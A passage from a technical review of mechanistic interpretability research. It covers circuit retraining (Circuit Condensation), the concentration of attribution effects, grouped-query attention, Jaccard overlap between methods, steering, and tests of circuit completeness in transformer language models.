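The same results show that attention patterns can be a poor guide to which heads to test. Head 26.12 shifted its attention more than any other head under all three personas, but removing it hardly changed the output. Head 30.7 had the effect most specific to sycophancy, although its attention pattern had not stood out.

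### Retraining a model to use fewer edges

All the studies above searched for important components in a model whose weights stayed fixed during the search. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar instead retrains the model as the search goes on, so that a chosen behaviour runs through as few edges as possible. The method starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the open edges with a version of EAP-IG.
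2. Close the 30% with the lowest scores, so that they pass on values from the corrupted prompt.
3. Train a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights frozen, until the output through the open edges resembles the original model's output.
4. Check the result on new data. Keep the cut if accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the full model's and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try one half as large, down to 5% of the edges.

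The training target in the third step is the original model's full output distribution. If the target were the correct answer, the added weights could learn a new solution through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for a total of 32 settings with three runs each. The behaviours were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing the documentation of a Python function. The resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 settings, they were smaller than EAP-IG circuits of comparable accuracy in the original model. The average reduction was 8.1-fold (95% interval 4.9 to 13.7), and the largest was 316-fold.

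The reduction depended heavily on the behaviour. It averaged 18.2 for repeated sequences and 17.7 for the indirect-object task, but only 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for documentation. In the two exceptions, the retrained circuit was about twice as large as the EAP-IG circuit. It had 453 edges against 240 for agreement in GPT-2 small, and 1,877 against 798 for documentation in Qwen3-0.6B. Some behaviours seem hard to concentrate in this way, at least within the limits on accuracy and perplexity.

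Several controls show that the method needs both pruning and retraining. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Retraining with every edge open left the attribution scores about as spread out as before, with a median participation ratio of 0.99 times its starting value. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by an EAP-IG search gave circuits 4.7 times larger than the full method.

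Pruning gradually also mattered. In the settings where the final circuit had 16 edges or fewer, the full procedure reached a median accuracy of 0.965. Five successive cuts to the same size reached 0.450, and a single cut reached 0.026, even with four times as much training as one ordinary round. For circuits of more than 200 edges, five cuts worked about as well as the full procedure.

The concentration was specific to the behaviour being trained. After retraining on the indirect-object task, the circuits that an EAP-IG search found for that task were a median of 16 times smaller than before, while circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. The choice of heads within a layer also mattered, since 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance when Senthil Kumar replaced every head that fed the output with another from the same layer.

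### Testing every edge, pair and subset

Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. The simplest is to count the individually necessary edges, those whose removal alone lowers accuracy by at least 5 points. The median share of such edges was 0% in the original models' circuits and between 2.5% and 15% after retraining. This share was closely tied to circuit size. In retrained circuits with eight edges or fewer, the median was 100%, while the largest documentation circuit had no individually necessary edges.

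Removing edges one at a time can't rule out that a smaller subset of them would be faithful. Senthil Kumar therefore tested every subset of edges in each of the 19 retrained circuits that had at most 13 edges, 5,952 subsets in all. Eleven of these circuits were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset was faithful. Seven of the other eight had one to three more edges than they needed, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 were enough. The matched circuits in the original models were too large for this test, since the smallest had 68 edges and the median was 416.

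An exactly minimal circuit is in one sense the opposite of concentrated, because no smaller part of it reaches the accuracy target and the effective subset at that level is therefore the entire circuit. Retraining makes the behaviour depend on fewer components across the whole model, which can remove any difference between the circuit and its effective subset.

An edge's share of a minimal circuit's effect can depend on which other edges are present. Senthil Kumar removed each pair of edges in 48 of the runs, a total of 169,476 experiments, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the two single effects. Every circuit, even those with only three edges, contained at least one interacting pair. The median number of interaction partners per edge was 7.4.

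The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small allows a comparison with the 26 heads to which Wang and colleagues gave roles:

| | Heads in the circuit | With a published role | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61 | 25 | 36 |
| After retraining | 24 | 17 | 7 |

Retraining raises the share of heads with a published role from 41% to 71%, because most of the heads it removes had no known role in the task. But it also removes eight heads with published roles. The smaller circuit keeps all three name movers and loses three of the eight backups, which is unsurprising because the method ranks edges while the name movers are working. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the smaller circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

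The S-inhibition heads still work much as Wang and colleagues described. When Senthil Kumar swapped the signal these heads carry, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of the prompt pairs, compared with 73.5% for a matched circuit in the original model and 64.5% for the whole original model.

Whether the retrained circuits are evidence about the original models depends on how much retraining changed the computation. The retrained circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible, it also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an EAP-IG circuit with the same number of edges. In the median setting, all of its edges were already in the EAP-IG circuit found in the original model.

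Including every edge of the retrained circuit would have required keeping a median of 13% of the edges in the original model's ranking, or about 265 edges in GPT-2 small. The original attribution scores thus placed the right edges among the candidates but did not pick out the few that would suffice after retraining. The retrained circuits show how few edges a behaviour can run through once the weights have adapted, which may be far fewer than in the original model.

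## Reasons to expect concentration and reasons not to

Retraining can route a behaviour through a handful of edges, but analysts can't infer from this what to expect in an ordinary model. Most arguments for and against concentration concern the model's mechanism. One concerns only how analysts choose circuits, which can make the effect look concentrated in almost any model.

### Narrow steps in a serial computation

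A transformer computes in steps, and a step that few components carry out can become a bottleneck. Suppose that a set *S* lies on every path from the tokens that differ between the two prompts to the output. Then, with the noising and denoising effects defined earlier,

$$N(S) = D(S) = m(x) - m(x')$$

When all the information a behaviour needs passes through one component *S*, corrupting *S* removes the whole behaviour and restoring *S* returns all of it, however many components work before and after it. If *S* passes information to 100 others that each contribute equally to the answer, noising *S* has an effect of 100%, while noising any one of the others has an effect of 1%. The circuit needs all 101 components, yet the measured effect is highly concentrated. The top 20 edges of the animacy circuits may be an example.

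The argument for concentration relies on a weak premise, that circuits have bottlenecks. The residual stream connects the embedding directly to almost every later component, so the architecture rarely forces all information through one component. A bottleneck has to come from training, which must leave the other routes carrying nothing relevant.

A mechanism with few steps can have many components at each step. Induction, which continues a repeated sequence, typically takes only two steps, one by previous-token heads and one by induction heads. But *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) had to remove 22 heads from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 28 from a 6.9-billion-parameter one, to do 80% of the possible damage. These counts may be too high, because the paper seems to have ranked heads for removal using their attention patterns, which can be a poor guide to causal effect.

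### Specialised heads

If each attention head performs one function, a behaviour that requires few functions should require few heads. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports this kind of specialisation in a small model with two heads, each of which learned a different circuit. In larger models, Li and Subramani found that the parts of circuits shared between tasks consisted mostly of MLPs, while attention heads appeared mainly in the parts that were not shared.

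This argument supports sparsity better than concentration. If a circuit is a chain of ten specialised heads and removing any one eliminates the behaviour, all ten have the same effect and the participation ratio is 10. Specialisation produces concentration only when some jobs matter much more than others, or when several heads share one job and a single head does another.

### A lenient cut-off

The remaining argument for concentration is statistical. An analyst looking for a sufficient circuit stops adding components once the circuit passes a test. This procedure doesn't require each component to contribute much, so a few could account for most of the effect.

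Suppose that four components each account for 20% of a behaviour and 400 others for 0.05% each, with no interactions. The circuit's apparent concentration then depends on the target:

| Target | Members in the circuit | Share held by the top four |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 100%, divided equally |
| 85% | 104 | 94% |
| 95% | 304 | 84% |

Every row uses the same model. At 80%, all four members of the circuit matter equally, so the effect is not concentrated, but at 85%, 4% of the members account for nearly all of it.

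Ranking errors add members that contribute little or nothing. To include every essential component, a circuit made of the top *n* components must also include everything ranked above the lowest-ranked essential one. Attribution patching ranked GPT-2's head 4.11 too low by 20 places, so any top-*n* circuit that includes it also includes about 20 heads with smaller effects. Exact patching will then show that a few members dominate, partly because the ranking was poor.

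Even careful searches leave some unnecessary components in a circuit. Senthil Kumar attributes the removable edges in the retrained circuits to accuracy staying flat over many cuts, which gives the search no signal that an edge is idle. The exactly minimal circuits had a median of 3 edges, while those with removable edges had a median of 6.5. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also note that their pruning left a few nodes with negligible impact, which they removed by hand before interpreting a circuit.

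### Parallel paths and long tails

Backups and parallel paths spread an effect over several components, as in the indirect-object circuit. This redundancy is a reason to expect each component to have a small effect when tested alone. It is only a weak reason to expect a large effective subset, because a few heads that can replace one another may together still form a very small one.

A more serious obstacle to concentration is that a few components may explain part of a behaviour while many others, each contributing slightly, explain much of the rest. Those who expect concentration and those who don't are then both partly right, and whether the effect counts as concentrated depends on how much of the behaviour an analyst wants to explain.

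The direct effects in Chinchilla had a few moderate values and a long tail of small ones. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding more edges. The tail matters more for certifying that a model is safe than for changing a behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes interpretability as very far from the confidence that certification would require. It warns that illusions about a model's internals easily mislead researchers, and that negative and backup heads complicate even causal evidence.

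### Components that serve many tasks

A model has far more behaviours than components, so many components take part in several circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the same point about single weights, which can contribute differently to each circuit they belong to.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) measured this sharing in a model whose internal units they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. This mixing presumably also spreads each sparse neuron's function over several dense neurons, so a behaviour that needs few functions may still need many neurons.

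Sharing components across tasks can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is, because a component that every task depends on, such as GPT-2's first MLP, can dominate the ranking for each task.

### Grouped-query attention

An attention head computes a query at the current position, compares it with keys at earlier positions to decide where to attend, and copies the corresponding values. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. With *h* query heads and *n*ₖᵥ key-value heads, query head *i* computes

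$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = h / n_{\text{kv}}$$

so each key-value head serves *r* query heads. Venkatesh argues that this sharing creates bottlenecks, and compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, in greedy order, to do 80% of the possible damage. Each cell lists the three models from smallest to largest.

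| Behaviour | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall, facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Factual recall, facts known to each model | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals instead of the one in its table.)

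The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia use different units, because removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads at once. In each of the three Qwen models, the five top-scoring heads for the indirect-object task all share one key-value head. Removing it therefore disables more query heads than the two to five that sufficed in Pythia. The difference in units could also explain the difference in induction, since removing six key-value heads can disable up to 42 query heads. The difference in factual recall is mostly too large to explain this way.

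Factual recall raises another doubt, because in the two larger Qwen models the top head for facts and the top head for indirect objects share a key-value head in the first layer. That key-value head may do something that many tasks need, in which case its large effect reveals little about how the model retrieves facts. Venkatesh's control cannot test this because it removed a random head from the middle layers. The count also depended on the choice of facts in Pythia-6.9B, where it fell from 93 to 4 when Venkatesh switched from the shared facts to the model's own.

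Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a difference in the opposite direction from Venkatesh's. They zeroed individual heads at three depths in six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Zeroing the most influential head changed 43–63% of answers in the models they list as multi-head, but only 20% in the grouped-query models. However, the 63% comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they list as multi-head although it uses grouped-query attention. Their result is therefore weak evidence against Venkatesh's.

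Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the factual prompts had different formats. Shared keys and values could plausibly concentrate effects, but showing this would require comparing models that differ only in their attention.

### Heads and neurons

A circuit described in finer units has more components, but they can be a much smaller fraction of the model's total. The published indirect-object circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 200 of the more than 400,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for subject-verb agreement. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when the other neurons were fixed at their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only these 200 were fixed.

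How a unit is defined matters as much as its size. Measuring the same MLPs by the coordinates of their output vectors, instead of by their neurons, produced circuits about 100 times larger. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the MLP's output. That vector can be non-zero in every coordinate, so one active neuron can look like thousands of small contributions. The paper suggests that neurons are better units because the MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately.

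A single neuron can have a strong effect within a circuit of hundreds. When the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had attribution scores above 0.5% of the total for the top answers. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. That neuron can therefore control one step of the reasoning, but the other 256 may also contribute substantially.

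### Training for sparsity, imitation or reward

Gao and colleagues trained models with sparse weights by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple Python tasks. When sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense models' circuits. Removing the sparse models' circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark had only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

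A circuit this small need not be concentrated, and the same is true of the exactly minimal circuits that Senthil Kumar found after retraining. Sparse weights also make a model of a given size less capable, and Gao and colleagues consider such models extremely inefficient to train. Korznikov and colleagues' limit on active neurons had a similar effect on circuit size. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, although this follows partly from letting so few neurons be active.

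The ordinary stages of training after pretraining may also change how concentrated a circuit's effect is. Senthil Kumar found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, reduced the participation ratio of edge scores to 0.76 of its starting value. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good answers that it produces itself. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning created a cluster of heads that were both highly necessary and highly sufficient, while reinforcement learning spread the adaptation over many heads without making any of them indispensable.

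Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared edge scores in pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters as they solved mathematics problems. One measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few edges have scores far from the rest. On the longest answer segments tested from one dataset, reinforcement learning lowered kurtosis from 303 to 189 in DeepSeek-Math and from 285 to 220 in Mistral. On the shortest segments, kurtosis rose in Mistral from 422 to 528. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also lowered kurtosis, but an entropy measure of spread often fell too, which suggests more concentration.

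These scores are first-order estimates of the effect of removing connections between whole attention and MLP layers during general text generation. They therefore suggest that reinforcement learning makes the whole model's attribution less sparse, but don't show that a particular circuit became less concentrated. Senthil Kumar's tests of reinforcement learning, on tasks with short answers, were inconclusive.

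### Experiments that separate the explanations

Suppose that an analyst has found an effective subset *K* and wants to know why the circuit's other members, *L*, have such small effects. Patching all of *L* together, first with *K* intact and then with *K* already patched, distinguishes four explanations:

| Why the members of *L* have small effects | Loss from patching *L* with *K* intact | Further loss from patching *L* after *K* |
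|---|---|---|
| A lenient cut-off let in idle members | none | none |
| They form a long tail of small contributions | about the sum of their single effects | about the same again |
| They are backups for *K* | little or none | large |
| They can substitute for one another | much more than the sum of their single effects | also more than the sum |

The output measure should be the logit difference, since accuracy can hide small losses. The test after patching *K* works only if some of the behaviour remains. If patching *K* removes all of it, as in the animacy circuits, the analyst can patch only part of *K*.

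The size of *K*'s own effect calls for different tests:

- If *K* is a bottleneck, restoring it in a corrupted run should return nearly the whole behaviour. *K* should still do badly on a faithfulness test, and faithfulness should rise only as the many components of the wider steps join the circuit.
- If *K* consists of specialised heads, removing it should do little damage to other tasks, and other heads from the same layers should not be able to replace it.
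- If *K* is something that every task needs, removing it should damage unrelated tasks about as much as the target task.
- If *K* looks small only because its units are large, splitting them should spread the effect. In Qwen2.5, this means removing query heads one at a time while leaving their shared keys and values in place. In Pythia, removing heads in groups of six or seven should make the effect look more concentrated.

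## Whether different interventions pick out the same components

Different methods of intervening on a circuit may yield different effective subsets of its components. If two methods yield the same subset, it is less likely to be an artefact of either method, as long as they could have yielded different ones.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly including any given idle component of a circuit in their top group. Both will include that component only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they make the same errors, in which case the second method adds no information.

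EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, so the same downstream nonlinearity can mislead both. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) has a less obvious connection to these errors. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to learn a ranking of components by training. At every training step, MAttr draws a random budget *k* and converts the components' scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to *k*. It then mixes each component's value with its corrupted value according to these weights, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour.

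Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient at MAttr's first training step is a first-order attribution score, and that one step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Agreement between gradient attribution and a briefly trained MAttr therefore partly follows from how MAttr is trained. After full training, MAttr and the weaker gradient methods still ranked attention heads similarly, but their MLP rankings clearly differed. MAttr's rankings were also similar to those from exact patching. This agreement is more informative because exact patching uses no gradients.

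If two methods use the same prompts, both will favour components whose effects happen to be large in that sample, so it is better to run them on separate halves of the data. Using the same replacement value has a similar effect. In Dhawan's fly network, replacement values averaged over the same stimulus made small sets of connections look sufficient when they were not. Two searches that both used those averages could have agreed on the same misleading set.

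### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the ratio of shared members to all members that Méloux and colleagues computed for edges:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two random subsets *A* and *B* of a pool of *n* members share |*A*||*B*|/*n* members on average. Two 5-member subsets of a 25-member circuit therefore share one member on average, and an overlap of one member gives a Jaccard index of 1/9, or 0.11. The number of shared members follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues used to test whether circuits for different tasks overlap more than expected by chance.

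| Members shared by two sets of 5 | Jaccard index | Probability in a pool of 25 | Probability in a pool of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 46% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 or 5 | 0.67 or 1 | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

An overlap of at least two components is strong evidence if the pool is all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but within a 25-member circuit it happens by chance a quarter of the time. The circuit is the right pool for a claim about concentration, as it is for random controls.

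Sheng and Fu (2026) show how misleading an overlap can be without this baseline in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and extracted circuits from two models, one dense and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. On prompts that both models solved, the average Jaccard index between their ten top-scoring attention heads was 0.67, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the code had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. With ties broken at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

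A separate analysis without ties, based on attribution to individual weights, gave an index of 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 expected by chance. A high index can be just as uninformative. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model and compared groups of connections, the index was 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75–0.77 in the sparse model.

These results compare two models, not two methods applied to one model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so separately trained models can have the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. Near-zero overlap between the two models therefore does not imply that noising and denoising would pick out different components within either one.

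### Removing a behaviour and preserving it

Noising and denoising should agree on a bottleneck, but they can disagree about other components without either being wrong. The same is true of methods trained for different purposes. MAttr patches everything outside the selected set and learns which components preserve the behaviour. JuntaLearner patches the set itself and learns which components remove it. *Slaying the Hydra* compares them on 15 combinations of model and task, using one JuntaLearner configuration per model:

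| Measure | JuntaLearner, average | MAttr, average | Better in more combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (kill) | 0.65 | 0.55 | JuntaLearner, 12 of 15 |
| Task specificity (net) | 0.48 | 0.36 | JuntaLearner, 13 of 15 |
| Faithfulness | 0.59 | 0.58 | MAttr, 8 of 15 |

The paper attributes the difference to the training objectives. This fits the results for removal, but the methods nearly tie on faithfulness, and they also differ in other ways. MAttr draws a new random budget at every step, while JuntaLearner moves from large sets to smaller ones. When the researchers changed only JuntaLearner's objective, training on noising alone did at least as well as combining noising and denoising. The comparison also reports the rankings' scores, not which components they share. The rankings must differ somewhere, but two rankings that share nine of their top ten heads could still score very differently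 if the head that differs is important.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested the same heads for both removal and recovery. The researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and measured how the balance between the symbols changed the model's preference between two answer words. Removal is the share of this change that disappears when a set of heads is zeroed. Recovery measures how closely the change reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the opposite balance. A greedy search selected sets of up to 12 heads that did well on both measures.

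When one symbol always came first, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery, as expected of a bottleneck. When the order was reversed, the search needed all 12 heads and reached only 0.66 and 0.76. Compared with sets of the same size chosen by sensitivity alone, the joint search improved recovery by 0.08–0.11 in three of the four orderings tested, but lowered removal by 0.02–0.05. So even within one model, the best heads for removal were not quite the best for recovery.

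Li and colleagues then kept the selected heads fixed and tried eight ways of replacing their outputs. Across the four orderings, removal was always at least 0.52 and recovery at least 0.57. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on one replacement value, though it does not show that each kind of replacement would have selected the same heads.

They also repeated the selection with other answer words. The table compares the newly selected heads with the original ones, which they had selected using the answer words "various" and "successful".

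| New answer words | Jaccard index | Removal with new heads | Removal with original heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| A / B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| cat / dog | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

All three overlaps are far above the level expected by chance, which is below 0.01 for sets of this size drawn from the model's 384 heads. For "A" and "B", the original heads still removed most of the effect even though the two sets shared well under half of their combined members. Two sets with modest overlap can therefore share a large effect, which only a joint test will detect.

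### Several faithful circuits for one behaviour

If many different circuits can produce a behaviour, finding one that works is weak evidence of which components matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents a search for such alternatives. It learns which edges to keep, then searches again with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. On eight other datasets, mostly about grammatical agreement, the index for such pairs was between 0.05 and 0.11.

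The two indirect-object circuits share about twice as many edges as chance predicts, despite a penalty that discouraged sharing. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 32,491 edges, would share 46 on average, for an index of 0.019. The paper nonetheless describes the overlaps it reports as close to chance.

Over 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Twenty random sets of that size would almost never share even one edge, though the paper cites the small overlap as evidence against a common core. With those 11 edges alone, the model ranked the right name higher more than 90% of the time. The searches seem to converge on a small sufficient set, although they all used the same method and set the values of removed edges to zero.

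Three of the edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logits of names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it can't attend selectively. A plausible explanation is that it attends evenly to the whole prompt and lowers each name's logit once per occurrence, so the name that occurs twice is lowered more. That would produce the right answer by a different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues described.

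Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is puzzling if the edges only form a chain, because removing one should already block the path. No single edge is necessary, but redundant edges can still form a small effective subset. A search that excluded all three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded when the two possible orders of the names were treated as separate tasks, so pooling prompts changed the result here too.

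The tests do not establish the paper's further claim that the alternative circuits are active in the intact model, unlike backups that respond only to damage. Removing *A* lowered accuracy to 46%, although 93% of *B*'s edges were still in place. Either *B* needs the edges it shares with *A*, or other edges interfere with it when they are active. In both cases, *B*'s success in isolation does not show that the intact model relies on it.

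How much circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. A circuit is accurate if it scores the right name above the wrong one, and many circuits can do that. With another search method, edge pruning, the lowest overlap between any two runs on the indirect-object task was 0.064 when the target was the right answer and 0.340 when it was the model's full output distribution. Some of the additional shared edges may serve general text prediction rather than the task, but circuits can clearly vary less under the stricter target.

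Arbitrary choices in a search can also produce different circuits. ACDC, an older method, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time and removing it if doing so changes little. When the researchers varied only the order in which ACDC tested heads within each layer, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. We would expect this if the model contains OR gates, because the order of testing then determines which edge survives.

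### Locating a decision and steering it

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. Successful steering does not confirm that an analyst has found the right components, because steering can succeed even when they have not.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed such solutions to matrix determinant and integration-by-parts problems in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. At the position of the wrong sign, they found the layer where that sign's lead over the correct one was largest. This layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task.

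They then subtracted a direction that represents the minus sign at a few late layers chosen on other data. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems. In Phi-4, it changed only 4.1% of wrong minus signs in determinants and 4.4% in integration, even though Phi-4's decisions were the most consistently late, at 97% and 100%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all models, so general disruption does not explain the successful cases.

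Phi-4's decision occurred in late layers but was not concentrated in a few of them, so the model is less of a paradox than the paper's title suggests. About 15 late MLP layers pushed towards the written sign, which had a median lead of 17.8 logits in determinants. Replacing the outputs of the 15 strongest layers with averages reduced that lead by only 1.34 logits.

Successful steering is also weak evidence about what causes the errors. In Llama, subtracting the same direction changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents a minus sign, whether or not the sign is correct. An analyst could therefore use it to change the answer without having found the components that cause the mistake.

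### Injected and natural signals

Patching and steering both insert values that the model did not compute from the prompt, and the model may process these differently from values it computes itself. Tang and colleagues could compare the two kinds of value directly because they trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. Models trained only on natural activations reported these well but often failed to report injected values, which suggests that they were inferring the activation from the text instead of reading it from the neuron.

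After training models on both kinds of signal, Tang and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its average and measured how much the reports' accuracy changed. By the participation ratio, reports of injected signals relied on fewer accuracy-improving heads than reports of natural signals. But when heads that made the reports less accurate were also counted, injected signals involved more heads, so which kind of signal is more concentrated depends on which heads are counted.

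The top heads for natural and injected signals overlapped more than random heads from the same layers, so the mechanisms are partly shared. But removing the top heads for natural signals damaged injected signals more than removing the top heads for injected signals damaged natural ones, relative to the damage from removing each signal's own top heads. The heads that matter most for injected signals therefore carry only part of the natural signal.

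Some of the difference may come from the size of the injected values. The best training setup for neurons drew injected values from a range ten times as wide as the natural one, and some of the top heads for injected signals respond specifically to large values. Activation patching uses values from real prompts, so it may be less affected. Still, the heads that transmit an injected value are not necessarily the ones the model normally uses. In Q8, for example, the model's ordinary predictions did not depend on the edge that carried most of Shih and colleagues' edit.

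### What a claim of convergence must state

A claim that different interventions identify the same few components needs four pieces of information:

- **The interventions compared.** This includes the direction of patching, the replacement values, and any gradients or prompts the methods share.
- **The overlap.** Report the sizes of both sets and the rule for breaking ties along with the Jaccard index.
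- **The chance level.** Draw random sets of the same sizes from the same circuit, matched by layer if the selected members cluster in a few layers.
- **The joint effect of the shared members.** Measure it under each intervention, on prompts that neither method used for selection.

Measuring the joint effect is necessary because a circuit that overlaps heavily with another can still leave out something important. Hanna and colleagues found that, across pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' components predicted fairly well how faithful each circuit would be on the other's task (*R*² = 0.74). But some EAP circuits were unfaithful even though they overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by hand.

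Suppose that noising and denoising each select five members of a 25-member circuit, using separate prompts, and that four members appear in both sets. The Jaccard index is 0.67, and chance would produce an overlap this large 0.2% of the time. If patching the four together removes 85% of the circuit's effect and restoring them returns 80%, the two interventions have converged on a small effective subset. If restoring them returns only 10%, the fifth member of the denoising set may be essential, and the analyst has to test it together with the other four before claiming convergence.

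## Judging whether a circuit analysis is complete

Four heads that carry 85% of a 25-head circuit's effect may carry a smaller share of the whole model's effect. If the circuit omits half of the mechanism, that half is also missing from the total used to calculate the percentage, and the four heads look more dominant than they are. The size of an effective subset therefore means little until someone has checked that the circuit contains the components the model uses.

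### Removing the same members from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues proposed that, besides being faithful, a circuit should contain every component that the model uses for the task (completeness) and none that are irrelevant to it (minimality). Nobody knows in advance which components the model uses, so the analyst tests completeness indirectly, by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and comparing the results.

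Let *F(S)* be the average logit difference when only the components in *S* compute their own values and everything else takes replacement values. A circuit *C* in a model *M* is complete if

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every subset *K* of *C*. When *K* is empty, this is a faithfulness test. When *K* is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to a model in which everything takes replacement values.

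Suppose a model can reach the right answer through path A or path B alone, and that it scores 1 when intact and 0 when all its components are replaced. A circuit containing only A also scores 1, so it is fully faithful. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 1 through B. This gap of 1 is the largest possible here. A circuit containing both paths has no gap, whichever set of components *K* is removed.

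The omission is harder to notice if both paths depend on an earlier component E. The table shows the scores for a circuit that contains E and A but not B.

| Removed from both | Circuit | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This circuit is perfectly faithful, and removing it from the model eliminates the behaviour, yet it is missing a path. Removing A alone is the only test that reveals the missing path. The indirect-object circuit has a similar structure, because the name movers and their backups rely on the same earlier heads.

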